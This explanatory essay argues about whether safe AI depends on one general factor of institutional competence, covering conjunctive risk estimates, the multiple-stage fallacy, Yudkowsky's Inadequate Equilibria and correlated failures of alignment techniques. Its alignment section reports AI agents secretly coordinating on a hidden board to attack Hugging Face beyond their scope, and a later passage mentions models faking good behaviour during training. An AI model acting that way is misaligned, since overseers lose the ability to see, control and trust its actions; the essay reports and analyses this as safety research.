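# Civilizational Adequacy as a Common Factor in AI Safety

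## The claim that safe AI depends on one underlying competence

Civilizational adequacy is the collective ability of a society's institutions to find and carry out available solutions to a problem in time. Many writers on the risks of advanced AI hold that a good outcome requires engineers to make AI systems that do what people intend, governments and companies to direct the technology sensibly, and developers to hold off building what they cannot yet build safely. The common-factor claim is that the world will tend to meet or miss these requirements together, because they all depend on this ability, that is, on how well organizations notice problems, judge them, decide and act.

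Whether safe AI depends on one underlying competence affects how to estimate the chance of meeting all its requirements. Suppose the world has a one in ten chance of meeting each of three requirements. Multiplying gives a one in a thousand chance of meeting all three, and a fourth such requirement would make it one in ten thousand, so a long enough list makes disaster look nearly certain. But multiplying like this is only right if the requirements are independent, meaning that learning the world had met one would tell you nothing about the rest. If a single cause settled all three, the chance of meeting them all would still be one in ten, a hundred times higher than if they were independent.

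### Three requirements and how each can fail

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In July 2026, a group of AI agents at OpenAI used a secret messaging board to plan an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing it and that they should go on. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the message as an example of misalignment.

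Governance covers the laws, agreements, agencies and company rules that direct how people build and use AI. It can fail when the people responsible for it lose interest. In 2023, OpenAI was calling for powerful models to be licensed, and governments were gathering for a summit on AI safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how the US federal government later fought states' attempts to regulate the most capable models, and how international meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption. Models kept getting more capable over the same period.

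Restraint means slowing or stopping the development of AI systems that nobody can yet build safely. It can fail even among people who see the danger. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith works through a race between two countries. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Suppose your country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you do better to rush too, because the risk is ten points lower and, if humanity survives, you prefer the world in which your country got there first. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and patience may well be the better choice. Both countries rushing and both holding back can each be stable, so a lot depends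 on what each believes about the other. Restraint also requires both to believe in the danger, since a country that doesn't will rush regardless.

Failure can also happen more slowly. In *The Closing Window* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, considers how governments could come to want restraint only after losing the means to impose it.

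### Long lists and the multiple-stage fallacy

An outcome is conjunctive if it occurs only when every one of several conditions holds, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five: deliberate killing by states, by other institutions, by individuals or by AI itself, and killing that nobody intended. Any one of these would be enough for ruin, so survival is conjunctive and requires preventing all five. Critch and Tsimerman rightly call this requirement a tautology, so it doesn't show how likely survival is. If each of the five had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, survival would still be close to certain.

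Estimates that multiply the probabilities of many steps are easy to abuse. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets stood at about 75%.

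Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses Silver's case to describe three forecasting errors. First, forecasters tend to multiply the wrong probabilities. Silver's estimate for the fifth stage should have assumed that Trump had already passed the first four, which would show that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. Even people who know this rule seldom update enough on a surprise they are only imagining. Second, forecasters forget that some stages may be optional because there can be more than one route to the outcome. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities, and multiplying enough middling ones pushes any estimate toward zero. Yudkowsky did not think optional stages mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital's later reference article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, includes them because Trump won enough delegates to avoid the sixth stage, a fight at the convention.

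"Fallacy" may be the wrong word, because it is a theorem that P(A and B and C) equals P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, readers relayed a recollection from someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a large prediction tournament, that the top forecasters there used the method all the time. Yudkowsky had also cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics works, which breaks the question into dozens of steps, as a ridiculous example. Kaufman (2016) responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, and one reader complained that none of the alleged errors was obvious in his figures. The multiplication is valid, but people put the wrong numbers into it, especially when they treat dependent steps as independent.

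Treating premises as less correlated than they are biases a risk estimate in a direction that depends on whether the premises lead to catastrophe or survival. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), chains together premises that lead to catastrophe and estimates the risk at above 10% by 2070. It warns that people may make this mistake, which would make catastrophe look too unlikely. When the premises are requirements for survival, the same mistake makes catastrophe look too likely.

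Disjunctive arguments can also mislead. The forum writer TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that someone who counts many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each will get a large total. In practice, people rarely calculate that total. They just call the case disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

### From a question about elites to a model of competence

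In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without the special efforts that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought necessary. Muehlhauser sketched an argument that they would, and credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details. In this argument, elites would probably take safety measures if visible signs preceded advanced AI. They did so for asteroids and have put large resources into climate change, and selfish interests may favour safety more strongly with AI than with the climate. Visible signs would probably come first, because performance in most areas of AI improves smoothly and new insights take years to refine. Once elites took measures, things would turn out fine, because leaders could find good experts by crude markers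 such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems could help with the safety problems, and arms races could be overcome.

Muehlhauser was not very comforted. He replied that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, put the chance of no visible signs above 10%, and expected the safety measures to fall short. The claim that there would be visible signs has held up best. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the American policy debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in computer security. People still dispute whether institutions turn such signs into adequate measures.

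In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser answered "probably not" and collected other people's answers, cautioning that the sample represented no particular group. Some of the answers already contain the common-factor inference. The Stanford philosopher Ken Taylor expected superhuman AI to emerge "in a context in which we make a mess out of everything", and concluded that we would very probably make a mess of it as well. Jonah Sinick, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the same inference to support a more hopeful view. Sinick was surprised by how well people had averted bad outcomes, given that states had used only two nuclear weapons though more than ten thousand existed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was hopeful for a reason that depends much less on general competence. He expected developers to face a series of control problems, each only a little harder than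 the last, and to have strong economic reasons to solve them as they came.

The list of requirements arrived in July 2022, when Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res, published *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90% within our lifetimes, counting misalignment alone and leaving misuse aside. People had told him that this sounded like a bet on hitting a very small target. He answered that survival was the small target, and sorted what it takes into three groups:

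- **The state of the world.** A workable plan for using early AGI to prevent disaster must exist, and a leading organization must know it, accept it and have time to carry it out. No government may flail around in ways that block the attempt.
- **Technical alignment.** Researchers whose work feeds directly into AGI development must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of this without an AGI to study.
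- **The inside of the organizations.** The teams must care about alignment in the right way and tell real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure. They must also avoid leaking the technology or splitting up and taking it elsewhere.

Soares then accused himself of the mirror image of the multiple-stage fallacy, which is multiplying lowish probabilities for things that are probably correlated. Under the heading "Correlations and general competence", he agreed that they are correlated, mainly "through the fact that the world is derpy", meaning clumsy and foolish, and he cited the US government's handling of COVID-19. If humanity can solve one of these problems, that is evidence that it can solve the others. Survival is therefore more likely than the product of the separate probabilities, and however many problems Soares adds to the list, his estimate cannot fall below the probability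 that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

Soares did not think he was wrong, but he named the one thing that could undermine his argument: humanity might soon start handling AGI far better than it seems to handle anything else. He suspected that many people quietly assume this about whatever part of the problem they know least. Technical researchers can see that their own field is in a shambles but trust the policy people to cope, and the policy people likewise trust the technical researchers.

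Alex Lintz discussed the model with Soares and by early August had published a different version, *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*. The pillars are technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the organizations that could deploy AGI. In Lintz's illustration, the world needs a total of 100 points across the pillars to succeed. It could score 33, 33 and 34, or 90, 5 and 5, but it would generally need at least a little of each. In one of Lintz's scenarios, partial success is wasted. The leading companies form a coalition with able leaders and a long lead, but the US government breaks it up under antitrust law, and one of the fragments deploys early for fear that the others will.

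Lintz expected progress on the pillars to correlate, partly because a more competent world would do better on all of them, and warned in a footnote against computing the odds as 10% × 10% × 10%. Success on one pillar can also help with another. A foolproof way of reading an AGI's mind might earn 60 points for alignment and, with little extra work, 60 more for deployment decisions, because anyone could check whether a system was safe. Lintz summarizes the MIRI position as saying that the pillars are very hard to attain in practice, "though not terribly hard in principle", and that a more competent world might well attain them.

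Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, separated two things that the earlier lists run together. The problem profile is the set of technical facts that make alignment hard or easy, for instance which kinds of training lead AI systems to scheme against their developers. Nobody controls these facts, and nobody yet knows them all. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which our civilization would avoid losing control of AI, whether it gained the main benefits of superintelligence or gave some of them up. The chance of avoiding failure is then a sum over every possible problem profile *i*:

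P(no failure) = Σ P(profile *i*) × P(no failure | profile *i*)

A highly competent civilization comes through even on hard profiles, while a less competent one has to hope for an easy one.

Carlsmith divides competence into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is waiting until the slime has melted before walking on.

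Carlsmith places a catch-all behind these factors, "backdrop capacity", which is how strong and functional a civilization is in general. It includes wealth, health and education, the quality of public discussion and forecasting, the trustworthiness of government and courts, skill at coordinating, and virtues such as prudence. Backdrop capacity contributes to all the security factors, sometimes indirectly, so it is a common factor in the plain sense of the term. But Carlsmith does not claim that it outweighs everything else, and he treats competence as having many dimensions, which he collapses into a single scale only for simplicity.

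### The argument in numbered form

None of these authors states the argument in quite this way, but its parts are all there.

1. A good outcome from advanced AI has several requirements, and the world must meet all of them.
2. Meeting each requirement depends on institutional competence.
3. That competence is largely one general factor, which carries over from one field to another.
4. Its present level is too low. (On the hopeful version, it is high enough.)
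5. So the world will mostly miss the requirements together. (On the hopeful version, it will mostly meet them together.)

Premise 1 is too strong. Soares conceded that a good enough technical solution might remove the need for good coordination, and Lintz's points allow for this trade-off. Governments competent enough to prevent everyone from building AGI indefinitely could do without alignment. A commenter on Soares's post, titotal, noted that the list also omits the premise that an early rogue AI would be sure to defeat us. If it might lose, missing a requirement would not necessarily be fatal.

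Still, substitution has limits. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post from August 2024, describes a world in which alignment works and AGI obeys its owners, but the technology spreads to more and more owners and whoever attacks first probably wins. Lintz's weaker wording, a minimum of each and enough in total, is easier to defend than "all of them", and the rest of the argument still holds with it.

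Premise 2 is easy to grant for governance and restraint, which are the work of institutions. It is less obvious for alignment, because mediocre organizations might solve the problem if it is easy. The requirements also share causes other than competence. Lintz lists the ease of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, as one important variable. If interpretability turns out to be easy, then alignment, deployment decisions and probably coordination all become easier, even if nobody becomes more competent. Correlated success across the requirements would therefore not, by itself, show that institutional competence was the cause. Other variables affect the requirements in opposite ways. For example, a larger number of developers makes coordination harder but may speed up the technical work.

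Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4, which are separate claims. Premise 3 is about the structure of competence, and premise 4 is about its level. Someone can believe in a general factor and think it is high enough, which is close to Sinick's position, or leave the level open. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield the power that AI will bring.

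One can also be pessimistic about present abilities and reject the general factor. Institutions might be too weak at alignment research because they lack trained people, at regulation because of lobbying, and at restraint because states distrust each other. Each weakness would then need its own remedy, and if the weaknesses were unrelated, the chance of meeting every requirement would again be the tiny product of the separate chances. Premise 3 is more hopeful in this one respect, because a shared cause raises the odds of meeting all the requirements if the odds of meeting each one stay fixed.

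Both optimistic and pessimistic arguments from history depend on premise 3. A botched pandemic response is evidence about how well AI will be handled only if competence carries over from public health to AI. Sinick needs the same assumption about carryover to draw hope from the decades without nuclear war.

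## What it means for a civilization to be adequate

Most of the vocabulary of adequacy comes from Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when you can expect to do better than experts and institutions. That depends on how well those institutions work, so much of the book explains why they fail.

### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

Economists call a price efficient if you can't predict its average movement. You might think a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of not moving. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, which is zero, so you have no reason to buy or sell. The share prices of large companies are close to efficient over a few months. Thousands of well-paid people look for errors in these prices, and whoever finds one makes money by trading on it, which also corrects the error.

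A market is inexploitable if you can't make unusual profits from its mistakes, even when you can see them. In Boomville, a town that Yudkowsky invents, 20,000 people who think house prices can only go up are bidding for 10,000 houses. Professional investors know that the local oil business may collapse, but they have no practical way to bet against a house. They can only decline to buy while the optimists keep bidding, so houses can stay overpriced for years. Houses are much less likely to stay underpriced, because anybody with money can profit by buying one.

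Adequacy depends on whether people have taken the good opportunities, including those nobody profits from taking. In Yudkowsky's terms, part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people there have already taken every obvious chance to do so. Adequacy always concerns a rate of exchange between two things, such as lives and dollars, or cures and hours of research, whereas inexploitability concerns a single resource, such as money or fame.

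Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression. The standard treatment is a bright lamp, but an hour a day in front of a small one didn't help, though a stay in sunny Chile did. Yudkowsky looked for a study of using much more light, found none, and hung about 130 LED bulbs around their home. Her depression mostly lifted. One recovery is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. If it does, medical research was inadequate at finding treatments for winter depression, but Yudkowsky still had no easy way to get rich or famous from knowing about this one.

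### How failure survives when everyone is trying

Academic grants show why such gaps stay open. Suppose researchers want citations and grantmakers want to buy as much health as they can. Suppose also that somebody will always take on a visible project that earns two citations per day of work. A project that would save many lives but earn few citations may go undone, but only until there is one researcher who cares more about the lives than the citations. The grantmakers will gladly fund that researcher.

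Now suppose the grantmakers want prestige instead, such as their names in the newspaper beside a famous physicist's. An altruistic researcher can't find a funder. If an altruistic grantmaker turns up, no qualified researcher wants the money, because the work would hurt their career. For the work to happen, both would have to arrive at the same time and find each other. Meanwhile, everyone in the system works hard, and all the money and time go to people competing for citations and prestige.

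Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups, and calls the sorting somewhat arbitrary. One is that the people who decide may gain nothing, or even lose, by doing what would help everybody else. In *Book Review* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrates this with made-up scores for how a central banker's reputation fares:

| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
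| Tight money (the respectable choice) | +10 | 0 |
| Loose money (the daring choice) | +10 | −10 |

If tight money leads to a boom half the time, the banker's expected score is 5. If loose money leads to a boom with probability *q*, the expected score is 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10, which is higher than 5 only when *q* is above 75%. So a banker who cared only about reputation would turn down a policy that raised the chance of a boom from 50% to 70%, even though it would be excellent for the country.

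Another cause is that decision-makers can't tell whom to believe. Someone selling a sound used car for $10,000 will say it is sound, but so will someone selling a bad one. Buyers therefore offer only $8,000, some honest sellers leave the market, and the remaining cars are worse on average. Economists call this the lemons problem. Yudkowsky thinks public warnings suffer from it too, since a person who knows about a preventable cause of death sounds much like everyone else demanding attention.

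The last group, to which Yudkowsky gives the most weight, is bad Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. For example, buyers use a poor website for classified ads because the sellers are there, and the sellers stay because of the buyers. They might all prefer a better site, and would stay on it if they all moved at once, but whoever moves first has nobody to trade with.

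### Infant nutrition, link by link

Some babies are born unable to digest food, and hospitals feed them through a vein. From 1961 the fat in the American mixture came from soybean oil, which has the wrong balance of fats for an infant. In a comparison that Yudkowsky cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 given fish oil after their livers were damaged. In 2012 only one American hospital, Boston Children's, could supply a better mixture, and selling it across state lines was illegal. By 2016 a doctor could apply for an emergency permit for a baby who already had liver damage.

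Yudkowsky looks for the explanation in what would happen to each person who tried to change things. He doesn't attribute the failure to a lack of caring, because some parents drove for hours every month to fetch the mixture from Boston while the ban lasted.

A doctor who gave a baby an unapproved mixture would lose their job, and a hospital that kept the doctor on would risk a lawsuit. A large trial might have persuaded the medical profession, but a researcher who proposed one was unlikely to get a grant, because scientists give most of the credit to whoever first suggests a result and little to whoever confirms it. A journal editor who insisted on confirmation would lose the most exciting papers to rival journals. Universities judge applicants by those same journals, because the strongest candidates publish there. An investor who wanted to sell the better mixture would have to pay for slow,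 expensive approval by the FDA, the US drug regulator.

Congress could have changed the rules, but few voters knew of the problem. Alexander guesses that about 10,000 parents might be affected, that a tenth of them would look into it online, and that a tenth of those could tell this true warning from false ones, such as those about vaccines. That leaves a hundred people to lobby the FDA. Politicians also avoid raising subjects if journalists would treat doing so as a blunder, and voters don't want to waste their votes on candidates who seem unelectable.

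All three causes apply here, and Yudkowsky warns that paying for the large trial would not have been enough, because doctors might never have heard of the results. His account is plausible, but he infers most of the causal links and doesn't measure how much each contributed. European regulators had approved the fish-oil product, so even a system with many of the same faults could get this decision right.

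Some failures may also have a simpler cause. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls his fights with bureaucracies. About two-thirds of the time, he says, he traced the problem to an "empty skull", a single person who could have solved it without making anyone worse off and chose not to. This is one person's recollection, and people who lose such fights tend to blame the official they dealt with. But if he is right, many failures that look like traps could each be fixed by replacing one person.

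### The Bank of Japan

The book opens with Yudkowsky's belief, based on reading economists' blogs, that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend asked how he could know that. In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank set out to double the money supply. According to the book, real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been falling, and then grew by 2.3%.

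Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures for Japan. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, but Barnett saw no clear change in the trend afterwards and little effect on unemployment. Inflation jumped briefly in 2014, almost certainly because of a sales tax increase, but the Bank of Japan did not sustainably reach its 2% target until at least 2022. Barnett concluded that the results didn't support the book's claims about them, but did not think the Bank had been wrong to create more money.

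Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog Yudkowsky had named as a guide, replied that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive but that the policy had helped. Total spending in the economy grew faster, share prices rose, and unemployment fell well below its level in the boom of 2006. Growth in the working-age population was slowing sharply, so keeping output on trend was an achievement. Sumner thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong, and Barnett roughly agreed.

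Another reader pointed out that the Bank never loosened enough to produce lasting inflation, so nobody had really tested the theory. This doesn't refute the theory, but the same reader thought it weakened the book's main argument, because an experiment that never took place can't have proved Yudkowsky right. *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap* recalls the foreign critics who scolded Japanese officials for ignoring their advice, and argues that stubborn politicians and bureaucrats were not the country's only problem. If escaping deflation was hard, the Bank may not have been passing up an easy solution.

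Well-regarded economists and Japanese governments pressed the Bank of Japan to create more money, and it resisted for years. It probably should have listened sooner, but the evidence doesn't show that doing so would have been worth trillions.

### Trusting your own judgment that an institution is failing

Aaronson draws a useful rule from the book, which is to be suspicious of your own idea if many capable people are competing for the reward it would bring. A blogger who says that IBM's shares are mispriced is almost certainly wrong, but one who says that a central bank is making a mistake could well be right, because even insiders who agreed might find it hard to act.

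Yudkowsky also argues that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution. He estimates that a person might, after years of effort, improve on their civilization's knowledge of some subject between zero and two times in a lifetime. They could put together a better solution for their own use from existing dissenting work about once a year, and choose between disagreeing experts much more often. He advises people to bet on their conclusions and to change their minds sharply when they lose.

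Yudkowsky mainly criticizes what he calls modest epistemology, the habit of deferring to established opinion because anyone who disagrees with it may be fooling themselves. Alexander thinks this part of the book is unfair. He defends the outside view, which means asking how often people in your position turn out to be right. Alexander's father used to leave sales presentations convinced that he should buy a timeshare. His family would remind him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he eventually accepted that he was probably no exception. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people accomplish great things. But people mostly use modesty to avoid disasters, which doesn't produce visible accomplishments.

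The outside view leads to absurdity when taken too far. About half of Americans believe in creation, but a biologist shouldn't put the odds of evolution at 50% because of that. Alexander offers no formula for how far to take the outside view and complains that Yudkowsky doesn't either. The advice to trust yourself is good for people with good judgment, but people with bad judgment will also think it applies to them.

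The Japanese example supports Alexander. Yudkowsky may have chosen the right economists and still misread what happened when the Bank moved toward their advice. Both reviewers repeated the story as fact more than five years before Barnett checked the figures. An institution's bad incentives are a reason to take its critics seriously, but we still need to check whether the critics are right and how large the mistake was.

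### Adequate at what, and by when

Adequacy is different from intelligent leadership, good will, wealth and state power, though it is easily confused with them. A clever central banker facing Alexander's scores would still choose tight money. In the grants example, even grantmakers who wanted only to save lives could leave the best project undone until the right researcher came along. Wealth helps, but Yudkowsky's worst example is American medicine, which has vast sums of money. State power can block a solution as easily as carry one out. The FDA had the power to keep the better mixture off the market, and the Bank of Japan had enough independence to resist its own government.

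A society's adequacy also depends on the problem. A university system may be superb at turning money into citations but poor at turning it into health, so calling the whole system adequate or inadequate without naming the problem conveys very little.

Adequacy also depends on how much time is available, though Yudkowsky's definition doesn't mention it. Infections from the tubes that hospitals place in large veins used to kill 60,000 Americans a year. Doctors knew that a five-item checklist, which included washing their hands, could cut the infections by half or more. Hospitals were slow to adopt such precautions, but by 2015 many had, and infections had fallen by 43%. If deaths fall in proportion to infections, each year of delay caused about 30,000 deaths. American hospitals were reasonably adequate at solving this problem over many years, but would have been badly inadequate if they'd had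 only two. With advanced AI, the deadline depends on how soon somebody builds a system that nobody can control, because a solution would be useless after that.

For a failure to count as inadequacy, people must also have been able to find the solution and carry it out with the knowledge and resources they had. Otherwise no civilization would ever be adequate, because we can always imagine one with much cleverer people that would do better. Japan's deflation therefore counts as inadequacy only if it was a mistake Japan could have corrected, rather than a trap it had no way to escape.

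### One low level, or many different ones?

The common-factor argument depends on competence carrying over from one field to another. *Inadequate Equilibria* explains institutional failure in a way that counts against this, although it is often read as support because it describes so many failures. If institutions fail because of the incentives inside each system, their performance should vary with those incentives, even in the same country with equally able people.

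The book's examples vary in this way. Yudkowsky regards the short-term pricing of large companies' shares as the thing our civilization does best, while the housing market is prone to bubbles. The death rate from anaesthesia stayed the same for more than two decades, although anaesthetists studied safety extensively. In the mid-1980s their professional society issued standards, and patients who sued were more likely to win if an anaesthetist had ignored the standards. The death rate fell to less than a hundredth of what it had been. Yudkowsky contrasts anaesthetists with cardiac surgeons, who work in the same hospitals and made no such gain. Aaronson thinks his own field, theoretical computer science, is less broken than most because it needs no expensive equipment and is full of well-defined problems that any outsider can get credit for solving.

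Yudkowsky tells readers to "conceptually divide our civilization into areas of lower and greater competency", and warns that anyone who finds inadequacy everywhere they look is no longer observing anything. He also argues that if part of a system is inadequate, so is the whole, but this follows from his definition of adequacy. If one hospital ward passes up a cheap way to save lives, the society that contains it has passed it up too. This doesn't mean the other wards are any worse.

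The infant nutrition story makes a better case for a common factor, because the failure traces back from doctors and researchers to legislators, journalists and voters, and many other systems depend on the same people. Yudkowsky adds that the governments of rich countries face similar pressures and copy one another, so they tend to make similar mistakes. A weak legislature could therefore cause failures in every field that needs new laws. This common factor would be narrower than general competence, and it would affect governance and restraint more directly than technical alignment work.

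The requirements for safe AI could also fail together without sharing a single cause. Two countries racing to build superintelligence are in an equilibrium that neither can safely leave unless the other does too. A company that deploys a dangerous system bears only a small part of the harm, and a government may be unable to tell which experts to believe about the system. Alignment researchers have incentives of their own. These are all familiar kinds of failure, but solving one need not solve another. A treaty that ended the race, for example, would not help the government decide which experts to believe.

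The two views predict different patterns of reform. If competence is one general trait, a society should improve slowly and in many fields at once. If incentives explain most of it, one field can improve quickly while the others stay the same, as happened with anaesthesia. Measuring how competence varies between fields can test these predictions better than Yudkowsky's striking examples, which he chose because they were failures.

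## How a shared cause changes the odds of meeting every requirement

Suppose a good outcome has five requirements, and there is a 40% chance that institutional competence is high and a 60% chance that it is low. Each requirement has a 95% chance of being met if competence is high and a 20% chance if it is low. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show most of the effect of a common factor.

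Taken alone, each requirement has a 50% chance, because 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. Somebody who thought the five were independent would multiply five halves together and get 3%. The correct method is to find the chance of meeting all five at each level of competence, and then average:

0.4 × 0.95⁵ + 0.6 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.31

With a shared cause, the chance of meeting all five requirements is ten times higher. Nearly all of that chance comes from the competent world, which meets all five 77% of the time, while the less competent world does so about once in 3,000 tries.

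For any number of requirements *n*, write *c* for a level of competence and *pᵢ(c)* for the chance of meeting requirement *i* at that level. Then, adding up over every possible level,

P(all met) = Σ P(*c*) × *p₁(c)* × *p₂(c)* × … × *pₙ(c)*

This assumes that the requirements are connected only through competence, so they are independent once you know its level. If more competence helps with every requirement, the chance of meeting them all is at least the product of their separate chances. It is at most the chance of the least likely requirement, since meeting all of them includes meeting that one. In the example, that upper limit is 50%. If one requirement had only a 2% chance, the chance of meeting them all would be at most 2%, however strongly they were correlated.

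A shared cause also makes each result evidence about the others. Meeting the first requirement raises the chance that competence is high from 40% to 76%, and the chance of meeting the second requirement from 50% to 77%. If each earlier requirement has been met, the chances of meeting the third, fourth and fifth are 90%, 94% and 95%. The product 0.5 × 0.77 × 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.95 is again 31%.

One failure lowers the chance of the next success to 23%. The drop is this large only because a competent world, in this example, fails just one time in twenty. If competent worlds also failed often, a single failure would be much weaker evidence that the world is incompetent.

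The common factor also has to make a large difference to each requirement, so showing that competence affects them all isn't enough. Suppose competence makes less difference, and each requirement still has a 50% chance overall but succeeds 65% of the time in the competent world and 40% of the time in the other. The chance of meeting all five is then only 5%, and one success raises the chance of the next to just 53%.

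### Improving the shared cause

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* popularized the similar idea of an existential risk factor. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines this as a factor that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, and a security factor as one that makes it less likely. Such a catastrophe would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* defines a risk factor more narrowly, as something that affects several other existential risks. This is closer to a common factor. War between great powers might not kill everyone by itself, but it could make many other dangers worse. Low institutional competence would be a risk factor in the same sense.

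In the example, improving the shared cause helps more than solving one of the problems. Raising the chance of high competence from 40% to 50% would raise the chance of meeting all five requirements from 31% to 39%. Guaranteeing one requirement would raise it only to 33%, because the competent world would probably have met that requirement anyway and the less competent world would still fail at the others. If the requirements were independent, guaranteeing one would double the chance of meeting them all, from 3% to 6%.

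These figures leave out how much effort each improvement takes. Making a whole civilization more competent could be far harder than solving one technical problem, so working on the technical problem may still be the better use of someone's time, even if solving it improves the odds less.

### When any one success would be enough

If meeting any one of the five requirements were enough, and the requirements were independent, the chance of a good outcome would be 97%, because all five would fail only 3% of the time. With the shared cause, the chance falls to 80%, because the less competent world fails at all five about a third of the time. Correlation therefore lowers the odds when any one requirement is enough, although it raises them when all five must be met.

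Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. In 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima nuclear plant. Having several backup generators helped little, because the tsunami that followed flooded most of them.

The usual way to guard against accidents is defence in depth, which means having several safeguards in case one fails. The psychologist James Reason pictured the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens only when the holes line up. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives the response to the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of well-separated safeguards. Governments could close borders, households could limit shopping trips and individuals could wash their hands, each regardless of what the others did. These safeguards were probably less separate than that, since many people look to the government to decide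 how worried to be.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how independent the failures of the main alignment techniques are. They imagine ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, and having ten techniques is no better than having one. Even if only one in a hundred of each technique's failures came from something that disabled all ten at once, the chance of losing all ten would be at least one in a thousand, which is ten million times the independent figure.

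Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train AI:

- people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they like;
- another AI does the rating;
- a weaker AI supervises a stronger one.

These three share almost all their weaknesses. For instance, each could fail if models learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging work is nearly as hard as doing it.

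Two less conventional approaches share fewer weaknesses with the rest. In one, a person breaks hard tasks into pieces that weaker AIs can solve. The other, called Scientist AI, would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. But both would probably require a lot of money or a large loss of performance, and Dung and Mai doubt that companies in a race would accept either. If companies refuse, their lack of restraint would also leave them with the techniques most likely to fail together.

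The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They don't measure how often the techniques fail together, and a weakness that two techniques share may never matter in practice. But their practical advice is still sound. They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different circumstances, often even over more reliable ones. In the example, a sixth backup of the same kind as the other five would raise the chance of success from 80% to 84%, while one that worked only 30% of the time would raise it to 86% if its success didn't depend on competence.

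### Which AI requirements are links and which are backups

Nate Soares's list treats most of its requirements as links in a chain, although Soares allows that a good enough technical solution might replace good coordination. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat some of the same things as backups. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
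- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us;
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that do want to destroy us.

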